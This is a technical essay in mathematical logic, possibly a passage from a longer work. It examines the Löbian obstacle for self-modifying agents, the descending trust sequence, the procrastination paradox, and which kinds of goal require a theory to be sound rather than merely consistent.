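3. If ψ(n) is false, then n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, so ZFC is inconsistent in this case as well. Tn proves this too.
4. Tn therefore proves that ZFC is inconsistent. This holds for every n, so J is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves J. Since PA is sound, every theory in the chain proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

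Less formally, if ψ(n) were true for every n, every condition in the chain would be met, and the theories would be inconsistent, like those in the unconditional chain. T0 can prove this, so it proves that some number violates ψ.

Assuming ZFC is consistent, this is a false Σ1 theorem. T0 is therefore not Σ1-sound, like S (the theory PA + ¬Con(PA)). It is also ω-inconsistent, because it proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, but also proves that ψ fails for some number.

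But T0 is much more reliable than S about weaker theories. T1 contains PA, so T0 proves the trust schema for PA and therefore contains R1. T1 contains R1 for the same reason, so T0 contains R2, and so on. T0 thus proves the consistency of PA and of each particular Rk.

No theory in the chain is the original source of the error in T0. T0 has a false theorem, so by the first-false-line argument one of its extra axioms is false. That axiom is false only because T1 also has a false theorem. T1 has a false theorem only because T2 does, and so on forever.

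### Other conditions

ψ refers to set theory, but the proof that T0 has a false theorem doesn't depend on this. The same argument shows that, for any condition ψ, T0 proves that some number violates it. Suppose that ψ is a condition that PA can check for each particular number. If some number does violate it, then for the smallest such n, Tn has the same theorems as PA, and the agents are back to a finite countdown. If no number violates it, the chain never runs out, but T0 has proved something false.

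Fallenstein's note mentions an alternative in which ψ refers to T0 itself. In the descending trust sequence, ψ(n) would then be "n does not encode a T0 proof of 0 = 1". This chain is also consistent. If T0 proved 0 = 1, ψ would fail at some smallest n, and T0 would have the same theorems as Rn, which is consistent. But T0 would prove its own inconsistency, and from this it would still prove that ZFC is inconsistent. ZFC proves that T0 is consistent, by the argument just given. If T0 did prove 0 = 1, ZFC would also prove that T0 is inconsistent, so ZFC would be inconsistent. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, and therefore in T0.

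Replacing provability with truth doesn't help either. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* adds to PA an endless list of truth predicates, each of which applies to sentences that mention only later predicates in the list. The condition ψ(n) governs the axioms for the nth predicate. The post then uses a sequence of sentences based on Yablo's paradox, each amounting to "all the later sentences in this sequence are untrue". If one of these sentences holds, the next sentence and all those after it are untrue. But the next sentence must then be true, because all the sentences after it are untrue, which is a contradiction. The theory therefore refutes every sentence in the sequence. If they are all untrue, though, each is correct about the ones after it, so these theorems can't all be true. The post concludes that the theory is unsound even if it is consistent.

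A more general theorem shows that any computable chain of theories that contain PA and trust their successors is unsound, however one constructs it.

### What the agents expect

Suppose agent 0 reasons in T0, agent 1 in T1, and so on. To justify building its successor, agent n must show that whatever the successor proves about its actions is true. It can do this by checking that n does not encode a ZFC proof of a contradiction, and then using its trust axioms. If ZFC is consistent, the check succeeds for every n, so every agent can justify building its successor.

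Yet agent 0 can prove that some agent in the line will be unable to prove its successor's theory consistent. T0 proves that there is a smallest n for which ψ(n) is false, and that Tn then has the same theorems as PA. T0 also proves that PA is consistent, and therefore that PA does not prove its own consistency. Since T(n+1) contains PA, agent 0 can conclude that agent n cannot prove T(n+1) consistent.

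T0 does not prove which agent this will be. For each particular n, it proves ψ(n), and therefore that agent n can trust its successor. So agent 0 expects the line to break down after some finite number of generations, but not after ten, a billion, or any other specific number. It reasons as if its theory were one of the Rk, with k too large to specify. Every later agent expects the same, and like the observer who reasons in S and waits for the search program to halt, none ever sees evidence against this.

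Each agent also reasons in a slightly weaker theory than the agent that built it. Tn proves everything that T(n+1) proves, because if T(n+1) proves a sentence A, then Tn can verify that proof using PA and infer A by the trust schema. Tn also proves that T(n+1) is consistent, which T(n+1) cannot prove. The theories never weaken all the way to PA, because each one contains all the Rk.

A commenter on Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2014) objected that such chains can't be useful, because one can collapse any computable chain into a single theory. Fallenstein agreed that T0 contains all the others, but replied that this was no reason to avoid T1. T0 plus the axiom Con(T0) is stronger than T0, so the same reasoning would rule out T0, and even PA. The weaker theories are useful because an agent that uses T0 can justify building an agent that uses T1, but not another agent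 that uses T0. Fallenstein added that the aim was not to actually use an unsound theory.

### Why Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rejected the chain

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered the descending trust sequence as evidence that agents can get around the Löbian obstacle, not as a theory for a real agent. They objected that T0 proves that ZFC is inconsistent and is therefore true only in nonstandard models, where some nonstandard number counts as a ZFC proof of a contradiction. A rational agent should not have to believe in such a proof to trust its successors. In their abstract, they acknowledge that their technical methods only partly address "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence".

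The unsoundness also undermines the reason for using proofs at all. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 post that announced the paper, explains that an AI that rewrites itself many times must not face a new, independent risk of catastrophe with each rewrite. For example, a one-in-a-million risk per rewrite would grow to about 63% over a million rewrites. Statistical tests leave some such risk each time. According to the post, mathematical proofs avoid it "if their axioms are semantically true".

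In the descending trust sequence, some of the axioms that express an agent's trust in its successor are false. One axiom of T0 implies that if T1 proves that ZFC is inconsistent, then ZFC is inconsistent. T1 does prove this, but ZFC is almost certainly consistent. So if agent 1 proves that it should put off some task until a search for a contradiction in ZFC succeeds, agent 0 will accept the proof, and the task will never get done.

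## Why the promised button press falls at a nonstandard time

No choice of the condition ψ makes the descending trust sequence sound. Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved a theorem that covers every chain of this kind, and Yudkowsky wrote it up in 2013:

If T0, T1, T2, ... is a computable sequence of theories that contain PA, and each Tn proves the trust schema for T(n+1), then none of the theories is sound.

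The standard model is therefore not a model of any of them. If they have models at all, those models contain nonstandard numbers.

### The proof

The proof uses the line of agents who all want somebody to press a button and don't care when. Agent i acts on day i and reasons in Ti. It presses the button unless Ti proves that a later agent will. The diagonal lemma turns this rule into arithmetic. It gives a formula P(x), "agent x presses", for which PA proves:

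P(i) if and only if Ti does not prove "for some j greater than i, P(j)"

Now reason inside Ti about the next agent:

1. Agent i+1 either presses the button or waits.
2. If it presses, then some agent after i presses.
3. If it waits, then by its rule T(i+1) proves that some agent after i+1 presses. By the trust schema, some agent after i+1 does press.
4. Either way, some agent after i presses.

So Ti proves that a later agent will press the button, and agent i waits. This holds for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so nobody ever presses it. But each Ti proves that somebody will, which is false, so none of the theories is sound.

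The theories are also ω-inconsistent. "Agent 7 waits" means that T7 proves a certain sentence. That T7 proves it is a true Σ1 statement, so T0 proves that agent 7 waits. The same argument applies to every agent, so T0 proves that agent 0 waits, that agent 1 waits, and so on, but it also proves that some agent presses.

The proof uses only one instance of the trust schema in each theory, and it doesn't matter what other axioms the theories have. A commenter on Fallenstein's workshop post suggested that a chain might be sound if each Tn contained further statements besides PA and the trust schema, but the theorem already covers such chains.

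Fallenstein and Soares call the agents' argument the procrastination paradox, by analogy with a person who always plans to do their work later. They also fit it into their own agent design, with pressing the button as the fallback action, which has utility 1. Waiting has the same utility as whatever the next agent chooses. The trust schema lets an agent prove that its successor will do at least as well as the successor's own fallback, which also has utility 1. The agent can therefore prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing, which is the proof it needs to wait.

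### Which agent presses in a nonstandard model

The theories in the descending trust sequence are consistent, although the theorem doesn't establish this. T0 therefore has models, and in each of them some agent presses the button. We can work out which agent it is.

The axioms of Tn express trust in T(n+1) on the condition ψ(n), where ψ(n) is the statement that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Let M be a model of T0. T0 proves that some number violates ψ, so M contains such a number, and it contains a smallest one, m. If ZFC is consistent, PA proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, so m is nonstandard.

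In M, every agent before m waits. PA proves that whenever ψ(n) holds, Tn proves ψ(n) and can therefore use its trust axioms. The four-step argument then shows that agent n waits. Since PA proves this for all n at once, it also applies to the nonstandard agents before m.

Agent m presses, for the following reasons:

1. Since ψ(m) is false, Tm has the same theorems as PA. So agent m waits only if PA proves that a later agent presses.
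2. An agent presses only if there is something its theory does not prove. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the agent's theory must be consistent, and so must PA, which it contains. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if any agent presses, then Con(PA)".
3. If PA proved that a later agent presses, it would therefore prove Con(PA), and by the second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.
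4. But T0 proves Con(PA), so Con(PA) holds in M. PA therefore does not prove, in M, that a later agent presses, and agent m presses.

The same reasoning applies to any other agent whose number violates ψ. So PA + Con(PA) proves that agent n presses exactly when n encodes a ZFC proof of a contradiction. For anyone who accepts that PA is consistent, "somebody will press the button" is therefore equivalent to "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC were inconsistent, m would be a standard number, and an agent would press the button at a standard time.

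If agent 0 reasons in R10, agent 1 in R9, and so on down to PA, the chain is a countdown of ten steps, and agent 10 presses the button. In M, the chain is also a countdown, ending with PA on day m, but it starts from a nonstandard number, so someone who watches the agents from day 0 never reaches day m.

*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) presents a nearly identical chain due to Albert Visser. In Visser's chain, Tn includes the trust schema for T(n+1) only if none of the numbers from 0 to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). If some number does encode such a proof, every theory from the first such number on has only the basic axioms of arithmetic. So in a model of Visser's T0, everyone before that number waits, and everyone from that number on presses.

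### What keeps T0 consistent

T0 has only nonstandard models, like M, so anything that excluded such models would make T0 inconsistent. For example, the ω-rule would let us infer "every agent waits" from "agent 0 waits", "agent 1 waits" and so on, which contradicts T0's theorem that somebody presses.

T0 would also be inconsistent if it could prove in some other way that every agent waits. It proves that agent n waits whenever ψ(n) holds, but it also proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, so an agent could still press the button.

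If all the agents reason in a single theory T that proves the trust schema for itself, T is inconsistent. The four-step argument is then the same for every agent, so T proves the general statement "for every i, some agent after i presses". T can also prove that it proves this for every i. By the agents' rule, T then proves that every agent waits, which contradicts the general statement. An inconsistent theory has no model, so there is no day on which the press could fall, not even a nonstandard one.

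The same failure occurs in the unconditional chain, where each theory trusts the next without conditions. PA can prove that every theory in the chain trusts the next, so it can prove that every agent waits. A theorem of Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Robert Solovay, which Łełyk and Walsh cite, shows that even much weaker trust causes this problem. If a computable sequence consists of consistent theories that contain PA, then PA cannot prove the single statement that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. In the descending trust sequence, PA can prove this for each link separately but not for all the links together.

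If all the agents reason in plain PA, each is in the same position as agent m. PA does not prove that a later agent will press, so the first agent presses immediately. The same is true for ZFC. The Löbian obstacle, which stops an agent from justifying even obviously safe successors, makes the agent do the right thing here. Fallenstein and Soares describe the obstacle "as the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox", and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

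The table compares the four cases, assuming that PA and ZFC are consistent and that the agents after the countdown all reason in PA.

| Theories in the line | What the agents really do | First press in models of agent 0's theory |
|---|---|---|
| PA for everyone | everyone presses | day 0, if the model satisfies Con(PA) |
| R10, R9, ..., R1, then PA | agents 0 to 9 wait, the rest press | day 10 |
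| Descending trust sequence | everyone waits | a nonstandard day m |
| One theory that trusts itself | everyone waits | no models |

In the last row, everyone waits because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that a later agent will press.

### How much trust is too much

In the proof with the button, each theory needs the trust schema only for the next theory's Σ2 theorems. "Agent j presses" is a Π1 statement, because it means that no number encodes a certain proof, so "some later agent presses" is Σ2. The resulting false theorem is also Σ2.

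Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, prove this stronger version for theories that contain only a weak fragment of PA called elementary arithmetic, or EA. According to their theorem, no computable sequence can start with a Σ2-sound theory and have each theory prove that the next is Σ2-sound. (They state it in terms of Π3-soundness, which is equivalent.)

Their proof uses the second incompleteness theorem instead of a button. Let D be the statement that such a sequence exists, and reason in EA + D:

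1. Take such a sequence and remove T0. In the sequence that remains, each theory still proves that the next is Σ2-sound. This is a true Π2 statement, because it says that for every n there is a certain proof.
2. Since T0 is Σ2-sound, it is consistent with every true Π2 statement, including this one.
3. T0 also proves that T1 is Σ2-sound. So T0 is consistent with the claim that the shortened sequence has all the properties D requires, and therefore with D itself.
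4. Since T0 contains EA, EA + D is consistent.

EA + D therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem. EA is sound, so D is false.

Σ2 is the lowest level at which this happens. Pakhomov and Walsh also construct a computable sequence of Σ1-sound theories, each of which proves that the next is Σ1-sound. The nth theory adds to EA the claim that there is a number p such that p encodes a proof of a false Σ1 sentence in IΣ2, the fragment of PA with induction only for Σ2 formulas, and such that adding a statement of Σ1-soundness to EA p − n times gives a Σ1-sound theory. Since IΣ2 is sound, no standard number p encodes such a proof. So this chain is also a countdown from a nonstandard number, but the false claim about p is Σ2, and the theories prove no false Σ1 sentences.

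The difference between Σ1 and Σ2 matters for agents that are actual programs. No program can follow the agents' rule exactly, because no program can always tell when no proof exists. A real agent would instead search for a limited time and press the button if it found nothing. If a program can calculate each agent's time limit, "some later agent presses" is a Σ1 statement.

In Pakhomov and Walsh's chain, such agents do press the button. If agent i waits, it has found a proof in Ti that a later agent will press. Ti is Σ1-sound, so a later agent does press. So infinitely many agents press. Each ran out of time before finding a proof that a later agent would press, even though such a proof exists.

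In the descending trust sequence, limiting the proof search does not get the button pressed if agent i still has time to check ψ(i). Apart from this check, the proof that a later agent will press is short and nearly the same for every agent, so with a suitable time limit every agent finds the proof and waits. Nobody presses, so the theorem that somebody will press is a false Σ1 sentence.

### The assumption that arithmetic can define the sequence

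The commenter on Fallenstein's post also noticed that Yudkowsky's write-up relies on an unstated assumption that arithmetic can define the sequence of theories. This is necessary because writing the formula P(x) requires a formula for "Tx proves ..." in which x is a variable. Fallenstein agreed.

The commenter added that this assumption has to hold for an AI. An agent that proves things about its successor must be able to work out which theory the successor uses, so the sequence of theories must be computable, and arithmetic can define every computable sequence. The objection therefore doesn't help agents avoid the problem, but it raises the question of what happens when no program can list the theories.

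*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) poses one such question: whether there is a limit-recursive sequence of Σ2-sound theories in which each theory proves that the next is Σ2-sound. In a limit-recursive sequence, a program guesses which theory comes nth and may revise its guess for each n finitely many times.

Łełyk and Walsh show that the answer depends on how a formula presents the sequence. The answer is no if, for each n, the formula picks out a program that lists the axioms of Tn, and each theory proves that the sequence has a next member. More generally, for any m of at least 2, no Σm formula can present a sequence in this way if every theory in it is Σm-sound and proves that the next is Σm-sound, but a Πm formula can.

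The formula could instead define the axioms of Tn directly, without picking out a program. A Π1 formula is then enough to present a suitable sequence of Σ2-sound theories, so the answer is yes. Each theory proves that the axioms satisfying the formula form a Σ2-sound theory, but it may not prove that a given axiom satisfies the formula.

So each theory in a sequence of sound theories can trust more complicated theorems of the next if the definition of the sequence is also more complicated. But any arithmetical formula that defines the sequence is Σm for some m, and the whole trust schema includes trust in Σm theorems, which Łełyk and Walsh's result rules out when the definition is Σm. Therefore no arithmetically definable sequence of sound theories has each theory proving the trust schema for the next.

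If the sequence doesn't have to be definable, there is an endless sequence of sound theories, each proving the trust schema for the next. Suppose instead that every such sequence ended. Then each sound theory would have an ordinal rank measuring how long the sequences starting from it can be. For every computable well-ordering, iterating the trust schema along it gives a sound theory whose rank is at least the ordering's length. But the relation "T and U are sound, and T proves the trust schema for U" is definable from the set of true arithmetical sentences. A classical theorem of computability theory shows that if such a relation has no endless descending sequences, its ranks all lie below the length of a single computable well-ordering. This is a contradiction, so an endless sequence exists. No formula of arithmetic defines it, so no agent could compute it.

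A stronger kind of trust rules out even undefinable sequences. Pakhomov and Walsh call a theory about numbers and sets of numbers Π¹₁-sound if all its theorems of the form "for every set of numbers, ..." are true, where the rest of the statement quantifies only over numbers. They prove that there is no infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound theories, all containing the standard base theory ACA₀, in which each theory proves that the next is Π¹₁-sound. The proof again removes the first theory and applies the second incompleteness theorem. It covers undefinable sequences because a set of numbers can encode an entire sequence, so a sentence in the theories' language can express that such a sequence exists without defining it.

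### A deferral with no base case

Jessica Taylor found a version of the paradox without theories or proofs. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probability that a program outputs 1, even when the program itself consults the oracle. Let Aᵢ be a program that outputs 1 if agent i presses the button, and Bᵢ a program that is meant to output 1 if agent i or any later agent presses. Agent i must press if the probability that Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1 is less than 1. Otherwise it may press or not. Bᵢ can't simulate all the later agents, so it uses the oracle to output 1 with the probability that at least one of Aᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ does.

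Suppose Bᵢ outputs 1 with probability below 1. Bᵢ₊₁ is no more likely than Bᵢ to output 1, so its probability is also below 1. Then agent i must press, which makes the probability for Bᵢ equal to 1 and contradicts the assumption. So every Bᵢ outputs 1 with probability 1. But then no agent has to press. The oracle can consistently give probability 1 to a press that never comes, because each Bᵢ gets its value from the next one and never from an actual press.

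One reader of Taylor's version attributed the problem to a missing base case. A recursive definition gives a result only if the chain of references ends somewhere, and here every agent relies on the next, so the chain never ends. The button is pressed if the chain must end, either because the universe is finite or because the first agent builds in a countdown.

This correctly explains why nobody presses on an ordinary day. But the same reader was wrong to call the agents' inference invalid in the descending trust sequence. Each step there follows from the axioms of T0, though some of those axioms are false.

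Requiring each agent to prove that a base case exists before it waits wouldn't help either, because T0 proves that some agent presses and, by induction, that there is a first agent to press. If T0 is consistent, it can't prove that somebody will press by some specific day, because it also proves of each ordinary agent that it waits. An agent that reasons in R10 can meet the stricter requirement of proving a press by a specific day, since it can prove that agent 10 will press.

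## Which goals need soundness and which need only consistency

How much an unsound theory harms an agent depends on the agent's goal. The agents in the descending trust sequence never press the button, although their theories are consistent. The same agents would not fail if their goal were to keep a valve closed. If T0 proves that a plan never opens the valve, then the plan never opens it, even though T0 also proves that set theory is inconsistent.

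### Goals as statements about a run

*A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) classifies requirements on programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems. It treats each run as an infinite sequence of states and distinguishes four classes of requirement by how often something good has to happen. Take a lamp that is on or off at each step. A safety property might require the lamp to be on at every step, and a guarantee property might require it to be on at least once. A recurrence property might require it to be on at infinitely many steps, and a persistence property might require it to be on at every step from some point on.

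If a program generates the run, these classes match the arithmetical ones, because we can compute whether the lamp is on at any step t. "The lamp is always on" is Π1, and "the lamp is on at some step" is Σ1. "The lamp is on infinitely often" is Π2, because it means that every step has a later one with the lamp on. "From some step onward, the lamp is always on" is Σ2.

Fallenstein states that the goal "do not destroy the world" is Π1, assuming that the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before any given time. The idealised agents in the button story break this assumption. Whether one of them waits depends on whether a proof of any length exists, so "agent 3 waits" is Σ1, and a consistent theory can be wrong about it. For example, S proves that agents who reason in PA all wait, because it proves that PA proves everything, but in fact they all press. From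 here on, agents search for proofs only up to a time limit, as any real agent would.

### Deadlines and prohibitions

Running the world for 1,000 steps settles whether somebody presses the button before step 1,000. PA proves the result of this calculation, so a theory that contains PA and proves the wrong answer is inconsistent. This holds even if the calculation is far too long for anyone to carry out, because the proof only has to exist.

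Prohibitions are safe too, since every consistent theory that contains PA is Π1-sound. A designer who cares only about prohibitions could even use the descending trust sequence. The valve will never open if each agent acts only on a proof that it will stay shut.

An agent can satisfy most prohibitions by doing nothing. Manna and Pnueli give the example of several processes that share a resource only one may use at a time. A specification that only forbids simultaneous use permits a program that never lets any process in. It must also require that each process that asks for the resource eventually gets it, which is a Π2 condition. A consistent theory can prove that a program meets this requirement when it doesn't. Suppose the program lets each process have its turn only after a search for a contradiction in PA has halted. The search never halts, so no process gets a turn, but S proves that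 the search halts and therefore that every process gets one.

A time limit removes the problem of promised actions that happen only at nonstandard times. "Every process that requests access gets it within 1,000 steps" is Π1, because a finite calculation would reveal any violation.

Sometimes an agent can find such a limit for itself. According to Manna and Pnueli, the usual way to prove that something good eventually happens is by induction on a measure of how far away it is. Suppose the measure is the length of a queue, and the agent proves that the queue gets shorter at every step until the agent's job is done. This is a Π1 theorem, so it is true if the agent's theory is consistent. If the queue has 40 jobs, the agent's job is then done within 40 steps.

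The agents in the descending trust sequence have a measure too. In a model of T0 in which the first press comes on day m, the distance to that press on day n is m − n, which falls by one each day. But m is nonstandard, so no agent can calculate a starting value, and the proof gives no deadline.

### Goals without a deadline

Goals of the form "eventually" need more than consistency. Suppose an agent can do some job whenever it likes, but plans to wait until a search for a contradiction in PA halts. For any such job, S proves that this plan works, even though the search never halts and the job never gets done. A Σ1-sound theory can't prove that the plan works, because every program it proves to halt does halt. Σ1-soundness also covers goals of the form "always eventually", because it implies Π2-soundness.

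Σ1-soundness is not enough for goals of the form "eventually and then forever". Consider a program that runs, one after another, all the programs PA proves to halt, and blinks a lamp each time one halts. Since PA is Σ1-sound, they all halt, so the lamp blinks forever. Now add to PA the false axiom "PA is not Σ1-sound". The new theory is still Σ1-sound, but it proves that the lamp eventually goes dark for good. An agent that relied on this theory and wanted the lamp dark for good would see no need to switch it off.

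This theory is nevertheless Σ1-sound. By a version of the second incompleteness theorem, even PA plus all the true Π1 sentences does not prove that PA is Σ1-sound. The false axiom that PA is not Σ1-sound is therefore consistent with PA plus all the true Π1 sentences, which is what Σ1-soundness requires.

Avoiding this error requires Σ2-soundness, which ω-consistency implies. Σ2-soundness also covers goals that combine the earlier kinds, such as "if requests never stop coming, answers never stop coming". This goal is met exactly when the requests eventually stop for good or the answers recur forever, so it is a disjunction of a Σ2 statement and a Π2 statement. Any such disjunction can be rewritten as a Π3 statement, and Σ2-soundness implies Π3-soundness.

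Goals can be more demanding when they involve a choice among infinitely many things. For example, "some channel carries infinitely many messages" is Σ3. PA + ¬ω-Con(PA), the ω-consistent theory that Salehi discusses, can be wrong about such goals. Suppose a program opens a channel for a property P when it finds a PA proof that some number lacks P. It then sends a message on that channel each time it finds a PA proof of the next statement in the series P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on. Since PA is ω-consistent, every channel eventually stops carrying messages, but PA + ¬ω-Con(PA) proves that some channel carries them forever.

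The table shows which condition on a theory guarantees that all its theorems of a given form are true. A theory that doesn't meet the condition may still prove a true theorem about a particular goal.

| Goal | Form | Example | What the theory needs | Consistent theory that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a deadline | Δ0 | somebody presses the button before step 1,000 | consistency | none |
| Never | Π1 | the valve never opens | consistency | none |
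| Eventually | Σ1 | somebody presses the button | Σ1-soundness | S, T0 |
| Always eventually | Π2 | every request gets an answer | Σ1-soundness | S, T0 |
| Eventually and then forever | Σ2 | the lamp goes dark and stays dark | Σ2-soundness, which ω-consistency implies | PA + "PA is not Σ1-sound" |
| For each of infinitely many things, eventually and then forever | Π3 | every channel eventually goes quiet for good | Σ2-soundness | PA + "PA is not Σ1-sound" |
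| For some one of infinitely many things, always eventually | Σ3 | some one channel carries infinitely many messages | Σ3-soundness | PA + ¬ω-Con(PA) |
| Any arithmetical goal | any | any of the above | soundness | every unsound theory |

### The cost in numbers

Suppose a press gives every agent 1, no matter when it happens, and takes 0.01 from the agent that presses. Agent 0 gets 0.99 if it presses, and 1 if it waits and a later agent presses. T0 proves that a later agent will press, so agent 0 waits. Every later agent does the same, so nobody presses and they all get 0. If they reasoned in plain PA, agent 0 would press at once and get 0.99.

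Now suppose that a press loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. A press at the next step is then worth 0.9 to agent 0, even if someone else bears the penalty for it, and PA proves that no later press is worth more. To justify waiting, T0 would have to prove that waiting is worth at least 0.99, which would make T0 inconsistent. So agent 0 presses. It still expects a contradiction in set theory to turn up one day, but this expectation no longer affects what it does.

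More patient agents may wait, but only for a limited number of steps. If a press keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, it is worth about 0.9900 after ten steps and 0.9891 after eleven. Agent 0 therefore waits only if it can prove that somebody will press within ten steps. This claim has a deadline, so if T0 proves it, somebody will press within those ten steps.

An agent could also allow for the possibility that its theory is wrong. If agent 0 thought there was a 2% chance that nobody would ever press, it would value waiting at 0.98 and would press if pressing were worth 0.99. If pressing reduced the payoff by 0.05, to 0.95, it would wait. The agent presses only if its doubt is larger than this reduction. An agent that treats every theorem as certain cannot have such doubts. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that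 reason with probabilities.

### Whether the false belief is harmless

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered but did not accept one defence of the descending trust sequence, that an agent's belief in a contradiction in set theory does no harm because no observation will ever expose it.

Consistency is enough for deadlines and prohibitions. But suppose someone sells tickets that pay 1,000 when a search for the contradiction succeeds. An agent that reasons in T0 and does not discount the future can prove that a ticket bought for 999 makes a profit of 1. In fact, it pays 999 and gets nothing back. It could buy another ticket every day, and experience would not correct the error, because the agent would never see evidence of a mistake.

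The same agent would refuse to rent a ticket for 1 per day until the payout. If the search checks one number a day, T0 proves that the search will not succeed in the first 1,000 days, and therefore that the rent would exceed the payout. So the false belief is dangerous mainly when the agent loses nothing by waiting.

Such cases need not be rare for an agent that looks for the easiest plan it can prove will work. It can prove that putting a job off until the search succeeds is as good as doing it now, and better if the burden will then fall on someone else. A person who believed in the contradiction might never rely on it, but a systematic search for provable plans is likely to find plans that rely on it.

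### Whether endless deferral is realistic

Jessica Taylor's version of the button story, which uses an oracle instead of proofs, prompted a discussion of whether anything like it could happen in real life. One reader doubted it, and thought it unreasonable to require correct answers to infinite decision problems when so many ways of reasoning fail on them. This reader's best reason for taking the problem seriously was that a person can see at once that somebody has to press the button now, so a formal theory of reasoning that doesn't capture this is missing something.

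Some infinite problems have no best choice. If pressing the button on day t yields a reward of 1 − 1/2ᵗ, each day is better than the one before, so no agent can choose optimally, even if it reasons in a sound theory. But the original button problem has an easy solution, pressing on day 0, and agents that reason in PA find it.

Consistency is enough for worlds that really end. If a computable world stops after some number of steps, PA can in principle prove what happens at each one, so a consistent theory that contains PA cannot prove anything false about whether somebody presses before the end. This holds even if nobody knows when the end will come. The argument is simpler if the agents know that day 100 is the last. Agent 100 waits only if its theory proves that somebody presses after day 100 but no later than day 100, and no consistent theory that contains PA proves that.

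However, agents prove theorems about their model of the world, so the failure can occur in a finite world if they model it as infinite. Manna and Pnueli assume for simplicity that every run is infinite, and extend a run that stops by repeating its last state or adding dummy events. This convention is sensible for operating systems, even though no computer lasts forever. But suppose the agents model their world as endless when it lasts only a million days. They will all wait, and the world will end before anybody presses the button.

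Discounting would prevent this, but it would also make the distant future matter very little. Taylor thought one could probably prove that agents act optimally under that condition, but she was not sure we want it. She asked whether a wonderful civilisation that dies after some finite time could ever be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. With a discount of 0.9 per step, everything from step 44 onward is worth less than 1% of the total. A gentler discount makes that step later, but there is always such a step.

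Taylor's question is a good reason to hesitate before discounting, but it does not show that her example requires soundness. "The civilisation exists at every step" is a Π1 goal, so if a consistent theory proves it, it is true, with or without discounting. Soundness matters if the civilisation has yet to reach the desired state. For example, "it eventually recovers from a disaster and then lasts forever" is Σ2, and a theory that is merely consistent could prove this of a civilisation that never recovers.

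### Whether soundness is an idle requirement

It can make sense to require that an agent's theory be sound, even though the theory cannot prove its own soundness without being inconsistent. Such a theory cannot prove its own consistency either, yet consistency still matters. An agent that acts on theorems of PA benefits from their truth without needing to prove that everything PA proves is true. In the design by Fallenstein and Soares, the agent checks its suggester's proof, but not a proof that its theory is sound.

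The first agent's designers have to make that judgement, and they can make it from outside the agent's theory. Löb's theorem does not prevent them from reasoning in a stronger one.

Set theory can prove that PA is sound, but showing that set theory itself is sound takes a further assumption. Fallenstein and Soares note that the theories in a countdown built on ZFC, like the one built on PA, are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory. This assumption also gives ZFC a model whose numbers are the ordinary ones, so it implies that ZFC's arithmetical theorems are true. Designers who reject the assumption may still have good reason to think ZFC is consistent, which would be enough for prohibitions.

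Designers cannot rely on testing to establish that a theory is Σ1-sound, so they have to ask what its axioms mean and whether they are true. If a theory is inconsistent, a long enough search will find the contradiction. But no amount of testing can show that a consistent theory is not Σ1-sound, because a program that the theory proves will halt could still do so later, however long it has already run.

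When an agent builds a successor, it takes over the role of designer, and because it acts only on proofs, it needs a proof that it can trust the successor's theory. If its own theory T is sound and proves the trust schema for the successor's theory, then the schema is true, so the successor's theory is sound too. The human designers therefore only have to judge whether the first theory in the line is sound. But if the line is computable and never ends, and each theory proves the whole trust schema for the next, then the first theory must be unsound.

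## Sound theories that keep part of the trust

If each theory in an endless computable line of agents proves the whole trust schema for the next, the theories are unsound. A designer who wants sound theories must therefore accept less trust. For prohibitions, an agent needs to trust only its successor's Π1 theorems. Fallenstein, working with Paul Christiano at MIRI's December 2013 workshop, found an endless line of sound theories that provides this much trust.

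### Trusting only that the next theory is consistent

The sound consistency sequence U0, U1, U2 and so on is like the descending trust sequence, but with a consistency statement in place of the trust schema. Un is PA plus a single axiom:

ψ(n) → Con(U(n+1))

As before, ψ(n) is the statement that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, PA proves each particular ψ(n) by calculation, so each Un proves Con(U(n+1)).

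Jacob Hilton's consistency proof for the descending trust sequence also works here. It differs only in the case where ψ(n) fails for some smallest n. In that case, Un has the same theorems as PA, U(n−1) has the same theorems as PA + Con(PA), U(n−2) has the same theorems as PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on back to U0. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent, and the rest of the proof is the same as for T0. So U0 is consistent, and so are the later theories. If U1 were inconsistent, for example, U0 would prove both that U1 is inconsistent and Con(U1), so U0 would be inconsistent too.

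The theories are therefore sound. The only axiom of Un that is not in PA is a conditional. Its "then" part is true because U(n+1) is consistent, and that consistency has a separate proof. This argument does not work for the descending trust sequence, where showing that the axioms of T0 are true would require showing that T1 is sound, which would require showing that T2 is sound, and so on forever.

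The agents' expectations also differ. T0 proves that some agent in its line will be unable to prove its successor's theory consistent. U0 does not prove this about its own line, because it is false if ZFC is consistent. But U0 can't prove that the line continues forever either:

1. U0 proves that if ψ fails somewhere, the first agent for which it fails reasons in PA and cannot prove its successor's theory consistent.
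2. So if U0 proved that the line continues forever, it would also prove that ZFC is consistent.
3. ZFC proves Con(U0), by the argument above, and a consistent ZFC has only true Π1 theorems. U0 can follow this reasoning, so it would prove its own consistency, which is impossible.

Agent 0 can therefore justify its own successor, but whether the line ever breaks down remains an open question for it.

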